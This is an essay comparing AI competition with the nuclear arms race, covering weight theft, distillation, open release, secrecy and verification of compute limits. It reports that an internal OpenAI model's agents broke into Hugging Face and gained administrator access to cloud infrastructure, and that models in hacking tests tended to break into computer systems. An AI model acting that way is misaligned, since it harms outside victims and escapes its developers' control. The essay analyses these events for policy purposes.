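In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within weeks someone had posted them online, though competition had little to do with the leak. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is a clearer example of theft for a rival's benefit. In January 2026 an American jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while working with technology companies in China. Ding was an insider, like Klaus Fuchs, and took technical designs rather than a finished model.

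The Hugging Face incident also revealed weaknesses that a thief could exploit. The agents reached "administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had an advantage over a foreign spy because they began inside the company's systems, but a spy could recruit an employee or use similar agents. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of the most capable future systems protect their weights even against well-resourced states. The company plans what it calls moonshot research to reach that standard, which suggests that existing security does not meet it.

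A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model itself. In distillation, developers train a new model on the answers of an existing one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

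These accusations come from companies that would benefit from restrictions on their rivals, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models improved. Competition is still the obvious motive, since distillation saves a lagging company much of the work of catching up. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic later called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation while saying that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

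Knowledge also moves when people change jobs. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, Kahn (2026) describes how researchers' departures raised doubts about Google's ability to stay at the forefront of AI. Most such moves are legal, and AI companies openly recruit each other's researchers, whereas Cold War governments treated a weapons scientist who wanted to work for a rival as a security threat. Such hiring makes it hard for any company to keep a method to itself for long, although a researcher who moves between two American companies does not give the technology to China or to a terrorist.

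### Open release as a way to compete

The most deliberate form of spread is open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. A company that is behind has good commercial reasons to do this. It gives up some revenue, but it can attract users and outside engineers who improve its software, and it makes a leader's paid product less attractive. Kroenig found a similar pattern among nuclear suppliers, which were more likely to help another state get the bomb when they had less power to lose by doing so.

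In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to the best American systems in reasoning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote days later that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first such release since 2019. Competition was probably a major reason for that release, but it cannot explain open release in general, because many researchers favor openness on principle and had published models long before the contest with China.

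The best open models are now Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. Keeping models closed therefore delays the spread of a dangerous ability but does not prevent it. OpenAI predicted in its account of the July attack that many outside models, including open ones, would soon be as capable as the models involved.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from open models. ThreatDown, which sells protection from cybercrime and so has an interest in reporting large numbers, counted 75 new models without guardrails on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. Many of these could be variants of the same few models, and the count does not measure how capable they are or how people use them.

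Evidence of catastrophic misuse is still mostly indirect. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) find documented cases of people planning attacks with help from AI, but they expect practical obstacles to limit the damage for now. They also report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They think armed groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, not AI knowledge.

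Kempkey and colleagues also identify the spread of AI capability as a driver of several risks, including war between great powers and terrorism, so rivalry may not be the only common cause. If capability would spread almost as fast without rivalry, through ordinary trade and research, easing tension between the United States and China would remove only some of the danger.

Limiting access can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face could not use commercial American models to analyze the attack on its systems, because their safeguards blocked the large volumes of attack code it needed to examine, according to TechCentral.ie. Willison (2026) argues that such unequal access makes software harder to protect. Unlike a copied bomb, which does not make a country's cities less vulnerable to an explosion, a copied AI model can help a company find and repair flaws in its own software.

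### Secret models and outside investigators

The model behind most of the July attack was for internal use only. OpenAI had tested it, but the public did not know it existed. Companies can use their strongest systems for research before anyone outside has examined them. An internal model can also harm outsiders, as this one did, without being released.

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and announced this the next day, while the Soviet and American governments hid the Kyshtym explosion and the Green Run for more than three decades. But OpenAI would have struggled to keep the attack secret, because Hugging Face had already announced on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems. The families living downwind of Hanford, by contrast, had no way to detect what the plant released.

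The outside investigators depended on OpenAI's permission. Three people worked at its offices for a total of six days and received more than a thousand records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and it could remove confidential information from their published report. METR wrote that it found no important deletions beyond those it noted. It also admitted it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions.

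The investigation did not cover the events of May or the quality of OpenAI's response, so it cannot show whether competition was one reason staff missed the warnings or restarted the tests so quickly. The public has only OpenAI's own account on those questions. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position when it both ran the weapons plants and decided what people could learn about them.

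Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, but it also increases internal secrecy. Until July 2026 the company had to share the full reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff see a version with minimal deletions. Anthropic cites its growth and the need for greater "internal compartmentalization", the same practice that Groves enforced in the Manhattan Project. This may protect information from thieves and competitors, but fewer employees can notice a mistake or object to a decision.

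Commercial competition explains part of this secrecy. OpenAI cited its intellectual property when it limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from its models' reasoning. Fear of misuse explains another part, because a full account of how the agents broke in would help other attackers. Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits could also have encouraged secrecy, as with the plutonium injections, though there is no direct evidence that they did here.

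### Who controls the technology

In the nuclear arms race, the state owned the dangerous technology, and private contractors built weapons only for the government. Private companies now hold the most capable AI models and sell access to governments, businesses and the public. The American government has had to rely on contracts, informal agreements and pressure to influence these companies.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had informed the administration "voluntarily". A review that depends on informal contacts can move quickly, but legislators and courts have little chance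 to examine it. The administration's concern was the hacking ability itself, so it might have intervened even without a Chinese competitor.

Defense contracts connect the companies more directly to national rivalry. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic.

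Truman, an elected president, kept the bomb away from generals who might use it too readily. In the 2026 dispute, by contrast, the executives of a private company tried to restrict what an elected government could do. People who distrust the government may welcome that restraint, but voters did not choose those executives and cannot remove them.

Competition weakened Anthropic's bargaining position because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier, as buyers could in the nuclear market Gheorghe describes. If every AI company had held to the same limits, the government would have had to accept them, change the law or build its own model. But a group of companies able to dictate terms to the government would be a dangerous concentration of power.

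Nobody has yet used advanced AI to free a company or a state from all outside control, so the worst form of power concentration is still a forecast. Anthropic nonetheless recommends that developers restrict what their own insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with AI once it can automate research. This is like extending the two-man rule for nuclear weapons to the president. However, the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not promised to follow it if competitors do not.

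### Competition as a check

Competition also spreads power. Several companies have models near the frontier, so none can decide alone who gets access to advanced AI, and customers who object to one company's terms can use another's model. Employees who think their company is reckless can speak out more easily because they can find work at another. Open models reduce dependence on any single company or government. Citizens had no such alternatives during the American nuclear monopoly.

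Dispersing power among more AI developers adds risk, since each one is another possible source of accidents, leaks or misuse. Open AI models have roughly the opposite effect of the coded locks on nuclear weapons, which prevent unauthorized use.

Companies under pressure have also asked for common rules. After the July attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). It has since called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports similar requests across the industry. A leading company may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but when a rule binds everyone, companies can no longer use the excuse that others will go ahead anyway.

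Commercial pressure can reward safety directly, because customers do not want software that leaks their data or attacks other companies. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, for example, giving the models the instructions and software controls used in ChatGPT reduced their tendency to break into computer systems, by a factor of more than 100 in the best case. The company had built those protections for its products but left them off the tests, where no customer would have noticed the difference. The market therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to make the models they sell reliable than to protect outsiders from the models they keep to themselves.

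## Production speed, copying and visibility in the two competitions

The United States built warheads very quickly in the 1950s, and it could not reliably count Soviet missiles until it had satellites. Yet discussions of arms control for AI often assume that nuclear weapons were slow to build and easy to see, while AI advances quickly and out of sight. Hatz lists both speed and difficulty of detection among the differences that critics of the nuclear comparison raise. If the critics are right, the methods that eventually limited missiles may be of little use for AI. The two technologies differ more sharply in copying, because anyone who has an AI model's file can copy it, while every new warhead needs its own supply of uranium or plutonium.

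### Growth in warheads and in computing power

The American stockpile grew from 299 warheads in 1950 to 18,638 in 1960, a 62-fold increase. That is about 51 percent a year, or a doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in October 2026 that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

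The table also includes other measures. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* covers the total capacity of AI chips rather than new sales, and Epoch AI keeps a list of the largest data centers.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American warheads | 1950 to 1960 | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
| Soviet warheads (estimates) | 1955 to 1960 | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
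| Explosive power of the American stockpile | 1953 to 1957 | 3.9-fold | 6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips | one recent year | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | the same year | 4.6-fold | 5 months |
| Computing power of the largest AI data center | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |

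The first row counts all warheads in existence, while the fourth counts only new chips. Their growth rates can still be compared, because when production grows at a steady exponential rate, the total stock ends up growing at about the same rate. Li's figure for all chips is close to the figure for new ones.

A bigger problem is that warhead counts ignore each warhead's power, while the AI figures adjust for quality. Epoch AI converts every chip into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024, by comparing how fast each performs simple calculations. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. The closest nuclear equivalent is explosive power, which rose about 240-fold between 1953 and 1957 as hydrogen bombs replaced fission bombs. By that measure, the nuclear build-up in those four years was faster than the current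 growth in AI chips.

None of these figures measures what the hardware can do. The blast from a bomb with a thousand times the yield destroys only about a hundred times the area, so megatons overstate the growth in destructive power. Raw computing power may understate the growth in what AI hardware can do, because newer chips run AI agents more efficiently than their calculation speed suggests.

The AI figures also cover a very short period. Warhead numbers grew by about 50 percent a year for a decade, then by about 11 percent a year from 1960 to 1965, and peaked in 1967. Growth in additions of AI computing capacity had already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

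Production speed depended on physical plants in both cases. The first bomb took years, but weapons followed quickly once the plants existed. During the early 1950s the United States built uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio and five reactors in South Carolina. The largest increases in the stockpile came after these were running, and between 1955 and 1960 the country added an average of about nine warheads a day. AI developers similarly have to wait for chip factories, buildings and power supplies. Weapon designers also learned to make a bomb with less material, much as engineers now get more calculations out of each chip.

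### Copying

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would be a one-terabyte file, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transmit in about 13 minutes. The original may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but a copy costs almost nothing to make and works just as well.

A stolen bomb design, by contrast, saves research but not production. Even with the information from Klaus Fuchs, Soviet engineers had to build reactors to make plutonium, and each additional bomb needed several more kilograms of it. This is why controls on materials could slow the spread of nuclear weapons even after the main ideas had leaked.

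Computing power limits how many copies of a model its holder can run at once. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model in the example would need at least 13 of them to run at all, and thousands to run at scale. Even so, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. And a criminal looking for one flaw in one program may need only a few copies, in which case a shortage of chips offers little protection.

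Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of this kind. GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backward from fixes that had not yet reached users. The test took place under controlled conditions, so it shows that the model can build such attacks but not how often criminals use it to do so.

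According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American nuclear test, and other countries took longer. Most of the AI gap is the time rival developers need to train their own models, so copying does not explain why it is short. But once one developer publishes a model with the ability, everyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it.

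Copying also makes it much harder to reverse the spread of AI. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and international inspectors then compared the country's production records with the uranium it still had. Some uncertainty remained because records of old plants are never exact, but the inspectors had physical material to measure. A company that promises to delete a model cannot prove that it deleted every copy.

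Hatz reports that Toby Ord, drawing on the Soviet spying at Los Alamos, thinks the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak about as fast as those of the Manhattan Project did, even with wartime security. Some people would put off most safety research until powerful AI is close and rely on secrecy to keep rivals away until then. Ord thinks this would leave little time for the research, because competitors would remain close behind. His argument covers only ideas, and a theft of model weights would be worse because the thief would not have to repeat the training.

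### Counting missile launchers from space

Aerial and satellite photographs helped end the American belief in a missile gap. U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. That August, the United States recovered film from Corona, its first successful spy satellite, by catching the falling capsule with an aircraft. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

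Missile silos were easy to observe because they took many months to build, and the excavation, concrete and access roads were hard to disguise. Submarines were also visible in their yards during construction. By the late 1960s each government could count most of the other's long-range launchers without its permission.

The 1972 freeze on missile launchers, part of the SALT I agreements, allowed about 1,050 ICBM launchers for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union, counting those already under construction. It relied on each side checking the other through "national technical means", mainly satellites, rather than inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with these means or deliberately hide what the other needed to check.

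Negotiators chose to limit launchers partly because they could count them. Satellites could not photograph the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I did not limit warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979, addressed this with a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, even if it held only one. The American Senate never ratified the treaty, but both governments broadly kept to its limits for some years.

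### Inspectors on the ground

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. Inspectors checked the declared inventories, watched the destruction and made short-notice visits to look for hidden missiles. The complete ban made violations easier to prove because inspectors needed to find only one banned missile, whereas under a numerical limit they would have had to find all of them.

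The treaty was hard to verify partly because the Soviet Union could keep making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it, using X-ray equipment to look inside the missile canisters. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Hatz cites a 2024 study by Hickey, who concludes from the treaty that AI agreements will depend on making permitted systems technically distinguishable from restricted ones.

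These inspections still had a gap, because the treaty required each country to destroy the missiles and launchers but let it remove and keep the nuclear explosives first. The inspections also depended on politics as well as technology. Moscow had resisted intrusive visits for decades, and Gorbachev's government accepted them as relations improved.

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, partly behind an organization that appeared to be civilian. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. AI resembles biology more than missiles in this respect, because much of its equipment serves both harmless and dangerous purposes.

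### What outsiders can see of AI

Large AI data centers are at least as easy to spot as missile silos. Epoch AI can name the sites that have held the record for computing power, with their owners and dates. Colossus 1, for instance, had computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. Trade records also show where chips go. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

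It is harder to tell from these numbers who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many companies rent computing power remotely. A Chinese firm could, for example, train a model in a third country. According to AsiaOne, the American government restricted such access in November 2026, which suggests that it thought counting chips inside China was not enough.

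A count can also miss smuggled chips. Stewart reports that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, roughly as many as Colossus 1 had when it opened. Chips China makes itself do not appear in import records either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, though he has an interest in presenting export controls as a success.

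The algorithms, the weights and the abilities of an unreleased model are mostly invisible from outside. A data center training a dangerous model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Satellite photographs of silos also left their contents uncertain, but the size of a missile limited how many warheads it could carry. The same chips, however, can produce models of very different ability, depending on what the developers have learned.

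### Proposals for verifying limits on AI

Most proposals for verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement keep it, start with chips because chips are physical. Hatz cites Baker's 2023 study of nuclear inspections, in which Baker argues that this approach could reduce the problem to a size that arms control has handled before, but only if governments develop the technical methods and institutions in advance. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue for controlling hardware, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

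Inspectors who know where the chips are still need a way to check how their owners use them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep a record of how it trained its models, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check that the snapshots fit the record.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a company has declared 100,000 chips and is secretly using 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors choose n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 is about:

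1 − 0.99^n

If inspectors examine 300 chips, the chance of detection is about 95 percent. The method is powerful and takes little effort, but it works only for chips on the list. If the same 1,000 chips are in an undeclared building, inspectors have no chance of finding them this way, however many declared chips they examine. Finding hidden sites would take intelligence work, and Sastry and colleagues note that chips, unlike uranium, are not radioactive.

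Better algorithms would make a limit on computing power less effective over time. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at one-eighth of the computing power that a dangerous ability currently requires. If researchers halve the requirement every year, developers can reach that ability within the cap after three years. SALT I had a similar weakness, since engineers put more warheads on each permitted launcher, but a launcher could hold only so many. Negotiators could lower an AI cap regularly, which would mean asking companies to use less and less of their hardware's capacity.

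Limits on training also do not cover models that already exist. A state could steal one or download an open one, then adapt it with much less computing power than the original training took. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel to releasing trained weights and recognize that such releases could undermine hardware controls. They therefore borrow the general logic of controlling inputs but not the details of uranium safeguards.

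Inspectors could test finished models directly, but a test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. An inspector who can copy a model's weights could also take the whole model. Inspections under the Baruch Plan would have posed a similar problem. Shavit's design tries to limit exposure by keeping the sensitive data at the developer's own site, but it would still require two rivals to trust the same chips and software.

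Some researchers propose more limited measures. Scharre and Lamberth, also cited in Hatz's review, recommend agreements on narrow military capabilities that both sides want to limit and can verify. Others suggest shared norms and voluntary disclosure for things nobody can verify. Such measures might reduce misunderstandings, but a government that feared losing a decisive race would probably not rely on them.

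### Limits on a general-purpose technology

When a government gives up a missile, nobody outside the armed forces loses anything. AI chips also run translation services, medical research and office software, so an overall cap on them would restrict much of the economy. Hatz notes that this is why several critics reject nuclear models for AI. A government would find it hard to accept such a cap even if it trusted the inspectors.

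The objection is strong against a ceiling on all computing power, but nuclear technology was never purely military either. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty check that nobody diverts a country's uranium to weapons, but they do not cap how much electricity the country can generate. An AI agreement could similarly leave most chips alone and cover only the largest training runs, or the share of computing power that companies use to build stronger AI.

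Most power reactors need uranium that is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the rare form, while the uranium in weapons is usually about 90 percent, so an inspector can learn a great deal by measuring that percentage. AI has no comparable measure. A model that writes good software can often find flaws in it too, and the computing power behind a model is only a rough guide to either ability.

Unequal starting positions would make any cap harder to negotiate. About seven times as much AI computing power is going to the United States as to China, so a freeze would preserve an American lead, while equal limits would force the United States to give up most of its advantage. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarizes, argue that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They think Moscow saw the Baruch Plan this way. They also doubt that a broad agreement on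 AI is possible until the major powers share some idea of what stability would look like. The SALT agreement came only after the Soviet Union had caught up in launchers.

### The talks and declarations of 2026

The American-Chinese agreement of September 2026, which set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents, does none of this. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which differ even on the name of the subject. The White House calls it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Berkowitz reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to use the new term.

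Berkowitz also points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such details in 1971, eight years after setting up the hotline. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion, and of unidentified objects detected by their warning systems if these could create a risk of war.

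The channel could still be useful because it does not depend on counting anything. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the July break-in and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have spent those days suspecting the American government. A quick message could have helped, but only if someone in Washington knew what had happened.

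In Shenzhen that November, the presidents still disagreed about rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned against regulation that could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping wanted the technology to remain under human control. Bessent presented their understanding on military AI as a major achievement. But in remarks quoted by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then spoke only of "major" actions and operations, a narrower version that could leave out a single drone strike.

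According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second. A commander could also comply by having one officer approve hundreds of the computer's recommendations at a few seconds each. The promise may still match what both armed forces want, since generals have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

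The Paris Call, a declaration of November 9, is more detailed. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut them down, including during training and internal use. The provision on training and internal use would cover a model like the one in the Hugging Face attack. The signatories also promise common methods of evaluation, faster alerts about serious incidents and protected channels for whistleblowers.

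The declaration contains no numerical limits and no inspections. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate", and the duty to shut models down applies only to those "within their control", which excludes copies of an open model on other people's computers. The declaration mentions the danger of people stripping safeguards from such models but includes no measures to address it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak.

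Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies among the declaration's signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each, including Britain and Japan. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. By Bogaart and colleagues' figures, countries other than the United States and China have together received only about 18 percent of AI computing power since 2022, so the governments that signed have authority over few of the chips. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did sign, so the declaration could still influence how they test and run some of the strongest models, but only as long as they choose to honor it.

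The agreements of 2026 are thus closer to the hotline of 1963 than to SALT I. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. If additions of AI computing power keep doubling every nine months, they will grow about tenfold over a period that long, so negotiators would need rules they can revise without starting again.

### What a poor match can teach

Hatz's 2025 review covers 43 studies that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Its main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear history provides warnings, as well as concepts such as deterrence that researchers can adapt. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments once took proposals such as the Baruch Plan seriously.

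Most studies that discuss an AI version of the IAEA also stress the idea's limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, software changes quickly, and private companies do most AI development. Many of the studies suggest combining parts of several existing institutions, including the bodies that set aviation standards and assess climate science, rather than copying a single one. Studies of domestic regulation are more optimistic. Some recommend the rule that nuclear regulators apply to power plants, which requires the operator to show that risks are below a set limit. A national regulator can demand access to a company's records, which a foreign inspector cannot do without a treaty.

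The review probably gives a somewhat favorable picture of the comparison. Hatz included only works in English that explicitly draw insights for AI from the nuclear case, and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with nuclear history or theory. Researchers who think the comparison is useless had less reason to write a study that would qualify. Hatz also acknowledges that there was only one nuclear age, so nobody can check what would have happened under different policies.

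SALT I worked without inspectors because missile silos were large, slow to build and fixed in place. Data centers share those properties, but model weights have none of them. An agreement about weights would therefore need a different method of verification, and nobody has yet shown that such a method exists.
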